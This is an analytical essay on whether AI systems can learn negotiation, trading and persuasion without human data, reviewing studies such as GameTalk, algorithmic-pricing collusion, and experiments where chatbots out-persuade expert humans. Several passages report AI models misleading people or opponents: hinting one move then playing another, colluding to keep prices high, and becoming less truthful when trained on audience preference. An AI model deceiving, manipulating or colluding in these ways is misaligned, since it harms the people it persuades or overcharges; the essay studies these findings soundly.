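Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned from nothing but the rules, GPT-3.5 had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and on human feedback. Liao and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Lewis and colleagues, whose agents didn't learn from a blank slate (*tabula rasa*). GPT-3.5 had no example games, but it already knew English, and presumably a good deal about how people haggle and what they consider a reasonable split. The sixfold improvement is therefore evidence that self-play can add something to human data, but we can infer very little from it about whether self-play can replace that data.

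Liao and colleagues suggest that self-play may have worked because GPT-3.5 was trained on human text. A language model learns from many writers and can imitate different kinds of people, so playing against itself may be more like practising with a varied group. Strouse and colleagues had to train such a group specially for Overcooked, whereas the variety in GPT-3.5 would have come from human data.

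One of their comparisons shows roughly how much self-play it takes to match human data about the game. Training GPT-3.5 on 300 of the human games collected by Lewis and colleagues, without any self-play, brought its score with people to 4.8. Ten rounds of self-play, or about 5,000 games, had brought it to 4.9. Adding two rounds of self-play after training on the human games raised the score to 5.7. So a developer who withheld records of negotiations but kept the rest of the model's training text would lose little and gain little protection. Withholding all human text would rule out starting from a model like GPT-3.5, which is trained on it.

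None of these experiments used self-play from scratch. Two untrained agents could probably learn to divide books and hats efficiently by playing each other, but in a private code that people wouldn't understand. With three books, two hats and a ball, there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible divisions, so if an agent and a person couldn't understand each other and each picked one at random, they would agree about 4% of the time.

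The developer could replace the chat with buttons for making and accepting offers. The agent would then need no English, but it would still have to guess how much a person will give up before walking away. Training against a stubborn partner might help with that, as it did for Chawla and colleagues, but it couldn't teach the agent that the Gnau may reject an offer for being too generous.

### GameTalk: learning to steer one listener

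In *GameTalk*, Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters to get better results in three games through conversation. Unlike Lewis, Chawla, Liao and their colleagues, they did not test their agent with people. Its practice partner and test opponent were both a fixed copy of the same model.

In a game where a buyer and a seller haggle over quantity and price, training with the most successful method raised the model's score as the buyer from 0.38 to 0.82, where 0.5 means an even split of the benefits. In rock-paper-scissors with conversation beforehand, another method raised its share of wins from 31% to 73%. The trained model would hint at one throw and then play another. In a game where two sellers set prices, it learned to argue for high prices and then undercut its rival.

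Talk should give no advantage against an opponent who throws at random, so these results depend on a listener who can be talked into a mistake. The listener also never learned from its losses, and neither did KataGo when an attacking program practised against it. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues list the lack of human tests as a limitation, so we don't know whether people would fall for the same lines.

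The researchers also found that, in the pricing game, the most successful version of the model became better at steering its opponent while its predictions of the opponent's moves got slightly worse. This fits poorly with Kumar and Garrabrant's view that a good psychological model makes manipulation much easier. The researchers measured the predictions without letting the model reason first, so the results may understate how well it could predict. But if the finding holds up, a test of how well a system predicts people could fail to identify one that is good at influencing them.

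But the training method would be hard to repeat with people. Besides points for winning, the model earned a reward for putting its opponent in a state of mind it could exploit. To calculate that reward, the researchers paused the conversation and had the opponent give the probability of each move it might make next. A program can answer that question thousands of times without the question becoming part of the game, but a person would soon wonder why the other side kept asking.

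## Markets: prices made of other people's beliefs

While a negotiator has to predict what one person will accept, a trader who plans to resell a share has to predict what a crowd will pay for it, and the people in that crowd are also trying to predict each other. Economists study this kind of reasoning with the guessing game. Each player secretly names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize.

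### Why zero is the equilibrium

The average can't be higher than 100, so the target can't be higher than 66.7. Naming a number above 66.7 is therefore never better than naming 66.7 itself, and a careful player rules those numbers out. If all the players do this, the average can't be higher than 66.7 either, so the target can't be higher than 44.4 and everything above 44.4 goes too. After k steps of this kind, the highest number left is

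100 × (2/3)ᵏ.

Ten steps bring it down to 1.7, and zero is the only number that is never eliminated. Everyone choosing zero is also the only Nash equilibrium, because in any other case a player who named the highest number would have had a better chance with a lower one.

Copies of a program that learned by playing each other would probably keep undercutting one another until they reached zero. But suppose that nine people average 36 and the program is the tenth player. If it names 0, the average of all ten is 32.4 and the target is 21.6, so it misses by 21.6 and loses to any guess between 0 and 43.2. The best guess x has to allow for its own effect on the average:

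x = (2/3) × (9 × 36 + x) / 10,

which gives about 23.1.

With only two players, the lower number always wins. If one player names 0 and the other 30, the average is 15 and the target is two-thirds of that, 10, which is closer to 0. Because 0 can't lose, a self-taught program needs no human data here. With a third player, 0 can lose. If the other two name 30 and 60, the target is 20 and 30 wins.

### What people guess

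Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had 67 people play the two-thirds version in four groups. Each group played four rounds, with a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) per round, and saw all the guesses after each round. In the first round the average was 36.7, so the best guess was about 25. Nobody chose 0, and one guess in ten was above 67, which is higher than the target can ever be.

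Nagel explains the guesses by levels of reasoning. A player who doesn't think about the others picks 50, the middle of the range. A level-1 player expects the others to average 50 and picks two-thirds of that, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects the others to be at level 1 and picks 22.2. Almost half of the guesses were close to level 1 or level 2, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or beyond. A player who stopped at level 2 was therefore close to the best guess, and one who reasoned all the way to zero would have done worse.

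The averages fell in every group as people gained experience:

| Round | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.7 | 37.7 | 32.9 | 36.4 |
| 2 | 28.6 | 20.2 | 20.3 | 26.5 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 3.2 | 8.3 | 8.7 |

Zero was still never the best guess. The players didn't seem to reason more deeply with practice. When Nagel measured each guess from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common choice stayed at about two steps of reasoning.

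Ignorance of people matters much less after a small change to the rules. In other groups the target was four-thirds of the average, which pushes guesses up towards 100, one of that game's two equilibria. A program that always guessed 100 in those groups would have made the best guess in every round except the first.

There is little evidence on how language models play this game against people. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) describes an experiment in which each person played against two language models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Both models picked 50, so any guess below 50 would have beaten them. These models were already old in 2025, and newer ones may do much better. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) includes the guessing game in a wider test, but with only two players. A model can do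 well on that version by working out that the lower number wins, without predicting the other player's guess.

Even if a current model guessed 23 against a room of strangers, this would be weak evidence about learning without human data, because its training data probably includes descriptions of the experiments.

### Keynes's beauty contest

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average choice. A reader who wants to win ignores their own taste and guesses which faces the others will pick, knowing that the others are doing the same. Keynes thought some investors took this reasoning to the fourth or fifth degree, or higher.

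As Nagel points out, the target in this contest is the average, not two-thirds of it. With more than two players, there are then infinitely many equilibria, since any number works if everyone names it. The players can't choose among them by reasoning alone, so they need a convention, as they did in the lever game. A program can't learn which convention people use through self-play.

Unlike a photograph, a share also pays its owner an income. Keynes calls forecasting what an asset will earn over its whole life *enterprise*, and forecasting the psychology of the market *speculation*. He says it isn't sensible to pay 25 for a share you believe is worth 30 if you also believe the market will value it at 20 in three months.

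We can use Keynes's numbers to estimate the value of predicting the crowd. An investor who knows only that an asset is worth 30 in the long term buys it at 25 and eventually gains 5. An investor who also predicts that the price will fall to 20 in three months waits, buys at 20 and gains 10. Failing to predict the crowd therefore halves the profit but doesn't cause a loss if the investor can wait. An investor who bought at 25 with borrowed money and has to repay it after three months sells at 20 and loses 5. Keynes similarly warns that investors who ignore short-term movements need larger reserves and should borrow little, if at all.

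Knowledge of people would be worth less if prices always reflected the available information, because there would be no predictable mistakes to exploit. Chicago Booth's *Keynes's 'Beauty Contest'* cites the financial economist Michael Jensen's 1978 claim that no proposition in economics had more solid evidence than the idea that prices do reflect it, but then points to the crash of October 1987. Keynes gave the example of American ice companies, whose shares were said to sell for more in summer even though everyone knows that winter is coming.

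### Which trades depend on knowing people

A computer can score a trader as easily as it scores a chess player, by subtracting what the trader paid from what they received. But markets involve many jobs, and some need much less knowledge of people than others.

Arbitrage requires the least knowledge of other people's beliefs. If the same share costs $100.00 in New York and $100.10 in London, a program can buy in New York and sell in London at the same moment. It gains 10 cents a share before costs, whatever made the prices differ.

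Order execution means carrying out a large trade without moving the price too much. Selling a million shares at once would push the price down, so a pension fund spreads the sale over the day. The program that does this has to predict how its own orders will affect the price, but it doesn't have to model why other traders respond as they do. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, say that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones. Self-play seems well suited to this training, though somebody still has to specify how the simulated traders respond.

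A market maker offers to buy and sell the same share all day, and earns the difference between the two prices. Suppose a share is worth $100, and the market maker buys at $99.95 and sells at $100.05. Each trade with an ordinary customer earns 5 cents. But a customer who has just learned that the share is worth $100.50 will buy at $100.05, and the market maker loses 45 cents. If one customer in ten has information like this, the gains and losses cancel out (0.9 × 5 = 0.1 × 45). So the market maker needs to know how often it faces better-informed customers, which it can estimate from how the price moves after each trade. In the simulations that Dou and colleagues ran, the market maker estimated what it needed to know about the other traders by fitting two straight lines to 10,000 past rounds.

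Bubbles are much harder for a trader who doesn't understand people. If a share worth $50 sells for $100, a trader who bets that it will fall is right about its value, but loses $50 if the price first rises to $150 and they have to close the bet. They needed to know when the other buyers would lose interest, which they couldn't learn from the company's accounts.

News is difficult for a similar reason. A company's shares may fall after it announces that profits rose by 10%, because traders had expected 15%. To trade on the announcement, a program has to interpret it and compare it with what traders expected.

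Long-term valuation depends partly on physical facts and partly on people's tastes. A program could estimate from geology alone how much copper a mine holds, but the copper's future price depends on what people will want to buy. Keynes lists consumers' tastes among the things an investor has to forecast.

### Is a price series human data?

A price series counts as human data by the definition used here, at least when people do the trading, because it records what they chose to pay. It contains very little detail, though, since one number stands for thousands of decisions and there are no words.

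The guessing game shows how useful such a thin record can be. Suppose a program sees only the average of each round, the nearest thing the game has to a price. In Nagel's two-thirds groups, each average was about 62% of the one before. A program whose only model of people is that this percentage will hold would guess two-thirds of 62%, or about 41%, of the last average. If we ignore the program's own effect on the average, its guess would have come within 3 of the target in all twelve later rounds, whereas guessing zero would have missed by about 11 on average. The 62% comes from those same twelve rounds, so the rule would probably do somewhat worse with new groups.

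A system given no price histories could still spot arbitrage, since this needs only current prices. It could also sell a large holding in equal slices through the day, or value a company from physical facts and hand-written assumptions about demand. But it would lack estimates of how prices respond to orders, which would make its execution and market making worse, and it would have no way to time a bubble.

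A ban on human data would be hard to enforce once the system began to trade. Its profits and losses in a live market depend on what other people paid, so if it learns from those results, it is learning from human data. A strict ban would have to stop it from learning from its own trades.

Whether such a ban would be worthwhile depends on what the developer is worried about. A system learns little from prices about how to persuade people. But it may well learn how a crowd reacts to a sudden burst of orders, which a trader needs to know to push a price up or down.

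### Programs that learn to keep prices high

A simulated market avoids the problem of live data. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two programs sell competing products to simulated customers. In each period, each program chose one of 15 prices. The programs had no information about the market and couldn't communicate except through their prices.

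Each program used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how good every price is in every situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the period before, so the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updated one of them:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how fast the program replaces what it learned before, and δ sets how much weight the program gives future profit. At first the programs chose prices at random, then they increasingly chose the price with the highest value.

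Calvano and colleagues measured the result on a scale where 0 is the profit under normal competition and 1 is the profit that the two firms would make if they acted as a monopoly:

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The programs ended up with a Δ between 0.7 and 0.9. If one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again. This punishment made undercutting unprofitable. When the researchers lowered δ from 0.95 to 0.35, so that future punishment hardly counted, Δ fell from about 0.85 to 0.16. This is good evidence that the programs weren't just failing to learn how to compete.

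DORA, the self-taught Diplomacy agent, did badly with partners it hadn't trained with, and so did the pricing programs. When Calvano and colleagues paired each trained program with a new partner, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%. They contrast this with Go, where nearly everything a program learns in self-play carries over to a real game, because different pairs of sellers learn to coordinate in different ways. The new pairs adapted in less than a tenth of the original training time, though at a slightly lower profit.

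Financial markets are different because a trader doesn't set the price. Dou and colleagues simulated two Q-learning traders who know what an asset is worth. If they buy a lot, they push the price towards its true value and reduce each other's profits. Both do better if they hold back, but each would gain in the short run by trading more. The simulated traders learned to hold back without any agreement or communication.

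They did so in two ways. When prices were informative, a large price movement meant that somebody had probably traded too heavily, and both programs then traded heavily for a while. This is much like the punishment in Calvano's market.

When random trades by others drowned out this signal, the programs held back because of a flaw in how they learned. If a program places a large order and loses a lot through bad luck, it gives large orders a low value and stops placing them, so it gets no new results to correct that value. If it is lucky instead, it keeps placing large orders until the average result corrects its mistake. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect, and both programs become too cautious, which happens to benefit them both. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

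Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and these programs have none. He has a point about the word, especially for the second mechanism. But whatever we call the behavior, both the profits and the costs to everyone else are above the competitive level.

The programs had no human data and still learned behaviour that would harm people. A seller doesn't need to understand its customers to overcharge them if its competitors overcharge them too. A developer who removed human data to prevent manipulation would therefore not prevent this kind of overcharging.

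But neither simulation contains people. Calvano's customers follow a formula the researchers supplied, a crude model of people in which sales fall smoothly as the price rises. In the trading simulation, some of the other traders buy and sell at random, while others buy more when the price is lower. Nobody in either market panics, follows a fashion or boycotts a seller out of anger. Calvano and colleagues also say they have no direct comparison between their programs and human sellers.

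The amount of practice required is another obstacle. The pricing programs typically needed about 850,000 periods to settle, and the trading programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion. Faster methods exist, and some financial markets produce millions of trades in a few days. But no group of people will behave the same way for 50 billion rounds while a program learns from them.

### Language models with trading accounts

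Recent tests of language models as traders use real prices, often in a backtest, where the model trades on past prices as if it didn't know what came next. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) notes that the model may already have read about what happened, and that past prices can't react to its trades. The benchmark therefore tests 21 models on live data.

*StockBench* (2025) deals with the first problem by using four months of prices that the models had not seen in training. Buying and holding the shares earned 0.4%. Most of the models earned more, and several earned over 2%. They also lost less when the market fell. The largest fall was between 11% and 14% for the best models, compared with 15.2% for holding the shares. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models foresaw anything, since a trader who keeps some money in cash also loses less.

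Models trained to reason at length were not consistently better than the others. The explanation given with the benchmark is that reasoning ability doesn't translate directly into good decisions in a noisy market. Another possible explanation, suggested by the guessing game, is that thinking further ahead helps only if the other players do so too. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

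*When Agents Trade* (2025) concludes more confidently that language-model agents can trade profitably in real time, although results varied a lot between agents and assets. One agent, DeepFundAgent, gained 8.61% trading Tesla shares, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.39. The Sharpe ratio is the yearly return in excess of a safe investment's, divided by how much the return fluctuates. A trader with a ratio of 1.39 needs about two years of results before the profit is two standard errors above zero, because (2/1.39)² ≈ 2.1. Another agent gained 40.83% on Tesla with a ratio of 6.47, which would reach that threshold in about five weeks. But if researchers try many combinations of agents, models and shares, a few will do very well by luck.

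I put even less weight on trading contests run by companies that sell AI models or trading tools, since a company can choose which results to advertise. A convincing profit still wouldn't show whether learning without human data works in markets, because these models also learned from human writing.

### When the other traders are machines

One objection is that programs are replacing human traders. If programs do most of the trading, a system that can predict programs might do well even if it can't predict people. In slides from 2023, Dou and colleagues cite estimates that algorithm-based hedge funds already accounted for about 27% of investors' share trading in 2017.

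Suppose, for example, that some of the nine other players in the guessing game are programs that always name 0, and the rest are people whose guesses average 36.

| Programs among the nine others | Best guess | How far a guess of 0 misses the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.1 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

As the people leave, knowing how they play becomes less valuable, and the self-taught answer gets closer to the right one.

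This depends on the programs naming 0, but GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 named 50. If six programs had learned from human data to name 23, and the three people still averaged 36, the best guess would be about 17.6. A newcomer would then have to predict programs that were predicting people. The pricing programs' poor results with new partners suggest that machines can also develop their own conventions, which an outsider has to learn.

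The beauty contest might also survive if unbiased programs replaced biased people. Keynes thought that professionals could play it among themselves without an ignorant public to exploit. *In the Long Run We Are All Herd* similarly argues that the contest comes mainly from the way financial markets developed, and only in small part from investors' biases. If so, the contest would continue because each program would still earn its money by reselling to the others.

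Figures for machine trading also overstate how far people have left the markets, because they can include trades that people decided to make. When a pension fund's managers get nervous and decide to sell, a program may place all the orders.

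## Persuasion: when the goal is a changed mind

Scoring a program that argues for a higher inheritance tax requires finding out whether it has changed anyone's mind, whereas a trading program can be scored from its account balance.

### Why a copy makes a poor audience

Suppose a program writes arguments, and a copy of it rates its agreement with a policy before and after reading each one. Training then makes the program more likely to write arguments that change the copy's rating. But the rating may change for reasons that wouldn't persuade a person. It might rise because a claim came last in a long message, or because the argument contained some odd phrase. If the copy is also being trained, the two can develop conventions that only they share, as the self-play agents did in Hanabi.

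Turning persuasion into a contest doesn't solve this. Two copies of a model could argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, then swap sides to make it fair. This is a two-player zero-sum game, so the minimax guarantee applies, but only as long as the judge stays the same. If a room of voters replaces the judge, an equilibrium strategy may lose. Chess doesn't have this problem because the same rules decide the result in training and in a real game.

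The score therefore has to come from people, which is slow and costs money, or from a model of people, which normally needs human data.

### The practice argument

This difficulty is the basis of an argument that AI will stay bad at persuasion. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about people, but they get very little practice at influencing them. The text may teach a model to predict what somebody believes or will do next, but it is less clear that it teaches the model what to say to change what they do. A developer could hire people for the model to practise on, which is expensive, or use other AI systems as stand-ins, which may not work. If neither option is good enough, even very advanced AI might remain bad at influencing people.

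The argument could fail if general intelligence produces good social skills without much practice, or if a system can persuade people through advantages that aren't social, such as knowing more facts.

A large AI company could easily afford to train a system on as many persuasive conversations with people as AlphaGo Zero played games of Go. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 conversations with people to train a system to be more persuasive. Their conversations averaged nine minutes, so that many would take about 8,400 hours and cost roughly £100,000 at £12 an hour, a typical rate for online participants. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, and the same number of nine-minute conversations would cost about £8.8 million.

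But the system would learn less from the conversations than it did from the games. A game of Go has an exact result, whereas a person's rating of a policy can change by several points for reasons unrelated to the conversation. People also remember the arguments they hear, so the developer would constantly need new people or topics.

### What made chatbots more persuasive

The experiments that supplied those conversations involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. A model's effect is how many points closer to its side these final ratings were, on average, than those of a control group that had no such conversation.

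Hackenburg and colleagues varied many features of the models and the conversations:

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of one 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
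| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (models from leading companies) | 0.6 |
| Training on the most persuasive earlier conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The reward model is the closest test here of the practice argument. It was a version of GPT-4o trained on the 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person would shift, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This raised the effect of a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o.

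Practice data can make a weak persuader much better. It helped the leading companies' models much less, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the reward model's choice among them to matter much. Training models only to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations didn't reliably make them more persuasive.

Telling the model to use facts worked better than any of the psychological techniques. Moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences) did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions. This is a correlation, because Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the models and instructions but not the number of claims.

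Models that made more claims also made more false ones. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the models to use facts, the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62%, and GPT-4.5's fell from 70% to 56% in one of the experiments. A model that has to produce 25 relevant claims in a few minutes may run out of true ones. The false claims don't seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but didn't persuade people significantly more.

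Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model combining all these features in the most persuasive way would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. In one of their experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive, and facts worked better than psychological techniques. A developer who tried to make AI safe by removing personal profiles and psychology textbooks from the training data might therefore end up with a system that persuades people almost as well as one trained on them. However, the models chose which facts to use, and they may have chosen well because they had learned from human writing what people tend to worry about.

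### Election dialogues

Opinions about candidates might be harder to change than opinions about policies, since voters often feel loyal to a party. During the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the top two candidates (*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The conversations changed people's preferences by more than video advertisements usually do.

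According to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, more than 5,800 people took part in the experiments on candidates, and another 500 took part in one on a local US ballot measure. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that the models were particularly good at softening the views of opposition voters, such as Trump supporters who came to see Kamala Harris more favourably. About a third of the shift remained weeks later.

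Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). The models' errors were also uneven. In a commentary on the experiments, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI can exploit gaps in its knowledge and spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when instructed to be truthful.

### Against champions and canvassers

None of this shows that AI is more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. To test that, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited experts and paid them to win (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). The conversations that Clark summarised come from this paper's four experiments, which had 6,923 people to persuade.

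In the first three experiments, people rated one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and were instructed to rely on information. The control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

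| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour; prizes of up to £1,000; about £8 bonus per conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; prizes of up to £1,000; a week with the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
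| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; prizes of up to £1,000; about £8.50 bonus per conversation; 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | As before, with about £10 bonus per conversation and 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament had started with 1,154 people. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten issues themselves. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. None of them beat the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and the largest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Of the people who had initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

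For the coaching, the debaters used a tool that let them chat with the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person. The tool could also show what the AI would have written at any point. After the coaching, the debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation. The AI's lead, measured the same way before and after, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant.

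Slowing the AI down worked much better. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of humans and AI systems, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion.

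This supports part of the practice argument. The AI seems to have won because it could deliver far more information, not because it had unusual social skills. But at human speed it still tied with coached debaters who had years of training and about 25 practice conversations, and a socially clumsy system should have lost to them. The AI did have the advantage of working in text, the only medium language models have practised much, and it didn't have to deal with anyone face to face.

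The fourth experiment used money. People had the chance to give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. (An earlier version of the paper, the one Clark summarised, put the AI's lead at 10.8 pence instead of 14.7.)

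These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, people who were given a new £1 donated similar amounts whether they had talked to the AI, a canvasser or neither.

There are other reasons not to generalise too far. The people being persuaded were paid volunteers who had agreed to sit through a conversation with a stranger, whereas voters can end the conversation. Friends or family doctors may also be more persuasive than any stranger. To keep the human persuaders from using AI, the researchers prevented them from pasting in prepared text, which may have slowed them down.

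### What happens without human data?

These experiments refute the claim that AI can't beat people at persuasion. They leave open whether AI could do so without human data. A system with no human text couldn't begin a conversation, and all of these models learned English, and most of the facts they used, from human writing.

The experiments do allow a rough estimate for a much narrower ban, where a developer trains a model on ordinary human text but withholds all records of who persuaded whom. Going by the 2025 results, a small open model would lose the 2.3 points that the reward model added, and a leading company's model would lose about 0.6. Leaving out personal information as well would take away about another 0.4, but the leading model would still be very persuasive.

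Other people may want those records too. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the 2026 experiments, doesn't allow researchers to share most of the transcripts, partly because transcripts labeled with their results could help someone train a persuasive model. This seems sensible, but it probably holds back people with small models more than it does the leading companies.

### Persuading a perfectly rational listener

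Economists have a theory of persuasion that needs hardly any psychology. *Bayesian persuasion*, which Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011, assumes a listener who interprets evidence perfectly and knows how the persuader chose it.

Suppose 30% of a dealer's used cars are good, and a buyer will buy a car only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. If the dealer offers no information, the buyer never buys. If the dealer offers a perfect inspection, the buyer buys the 30% of cars that pass. But the dealer can do better by committing to an inspection that passes every good car and three in seven of the bad ones. The share of cars that pass is

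0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6,

and half of these are good, which is just enough for the buyer. So the dealer sells 60% of the cars to somebody who knows exactly how the inspection works.

This closely resembles bluffing in poker, where the right share of bluffs leaves an opponent with nothing to gain from calling. A program could calculate either answer, but for the cars it has to know what the buyer believes at the start and how sure they need to be before buying. With real buyers, both numbers are facts about people, and those buyers don't always reason perfectly.

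Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used this theory to design a training method. A small Llama model with 3 billion parameters tried to persuade a larger one of claims from debate websites and similar sources. The listener rated each claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and the reward for the persuader, the only model being trained, was the change in its favour. They then tested the persuader on the same listener and on two it had not trained with. The table gives the average shift after three rounds of conversation, for whichever of two training algorithms did better overall.

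| Listener | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The improvement carried over to both new listeners, so the persuader hadn't just found a quirk of one model. But the choice of listener mattered far more than the training. The untrained persuader moved Mistral by 1.13 points more than it moved Llama, while training increased its effect on Llama by only 0.17 points. A developer who used Mistral as a stand-in for the public would greatly overestimate the persuader's skill.

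This experiment can't show which listener is most like a person. Cheng and You recruited 45 people to read transcripts, and these readers mostly judged the listener's changes of opinion reasonable. But Cheng and You did not measure whether the trained model could persuade a human, and they cite earlier work in which a model's ratings of persuasiveness matched human judgments poorly.

### Practising on simulated customers

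El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on a simulated audience and then did try one of them on people. They used two models with about 8 billion parameters each, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election and writing social media posts about the news. For the sales task, training went as follows:

1. The model reads a real product description and writes two sales pitches.
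2. GPT-4o-mini reads both pitches while playing 20 different characters. Each character comments on the pitches and picks one.
3. The model learns to imitate the pitch that most of the characters preferred. In one version of the method, it also learns to predict their comments.

The simulated customers preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the original model's 55.9% of the time. El and Zou then showed pairs of pitches to people and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). A result like this would be very unlikely if training had made no difference (p = 0.00016).

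This is good evidence against the practice argument's claim that AI stand-ins won't work. The gain was small, but it was almost the same size with people as in the simulation. However, El and Zou tested only one model on one task, and nobody had to spend money. A choice between two advertisements is also easier to influence than a political opinion. The stand-in, GPT-4o-mini, was itself trained on human data.

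Teaching the models to predict the customers' comments, which should have helped them understand an audience, slightly improved the average result in the election and social media tasks and made almost no difference in sales. As in the GameTalk experiments, skill at predicting the other side was only weakly related to skill at influencing it.

The trained models also became less honest, despite instructions to stick to the truth. One model wrote that a case for a sports watch was made of soft silicone, though the description it was given didn't mention the material. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't tell that the model had made this up.

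El and Zou report these changes as percentage increases, some of which sound worse than they are. False claims in the Llama model's sales pitches rose by 14%, but that was from 2.3% of pitches to 2.6%, or about three more in every thousand. In the election task, the share of its messages with disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. The rate rose much more in the Qwen model's social media posts, from 1.7% to 4.8%, but fell in the Llama model's posts, from 7.8% to 5.5%. So training on what an audience likes often makes a model less truthful, but not always.

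The models could learn to lie without examples of deception in the training data, as Lewis and colleagues' negotiating agents had learned to bluff. El and Zou's method rewarded whatever the audience preferred, and false details sometimes made a message more appealing.

### Is there room above the best humans?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have much less room to outperform skilled humans at persuasion than at chess. If a good human persuader already gets close to the largest effect that words can have, a more intelligent system won't do much better, whatever its training data.

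By a similar argument, evolution should have brought human persuaders closer to the limit of what is possible than human mathematicians. People have competed to persuade each other, and to avoid being taken in, for as long as they have had language, but natural selection never rewarded skill at chess or advanced mathematics in the same way.

The 2026 results are hard to reconcile with a ceiling on persuasion just above expert level. The AI's effect was about 40% larger than the coached debaters' and, in the donation experiment, more than three times the canvassers'. *AI is Not Normal Technology* had claimed that the prediction about persuasion was failing, and for short text conversations that claim now looks right.

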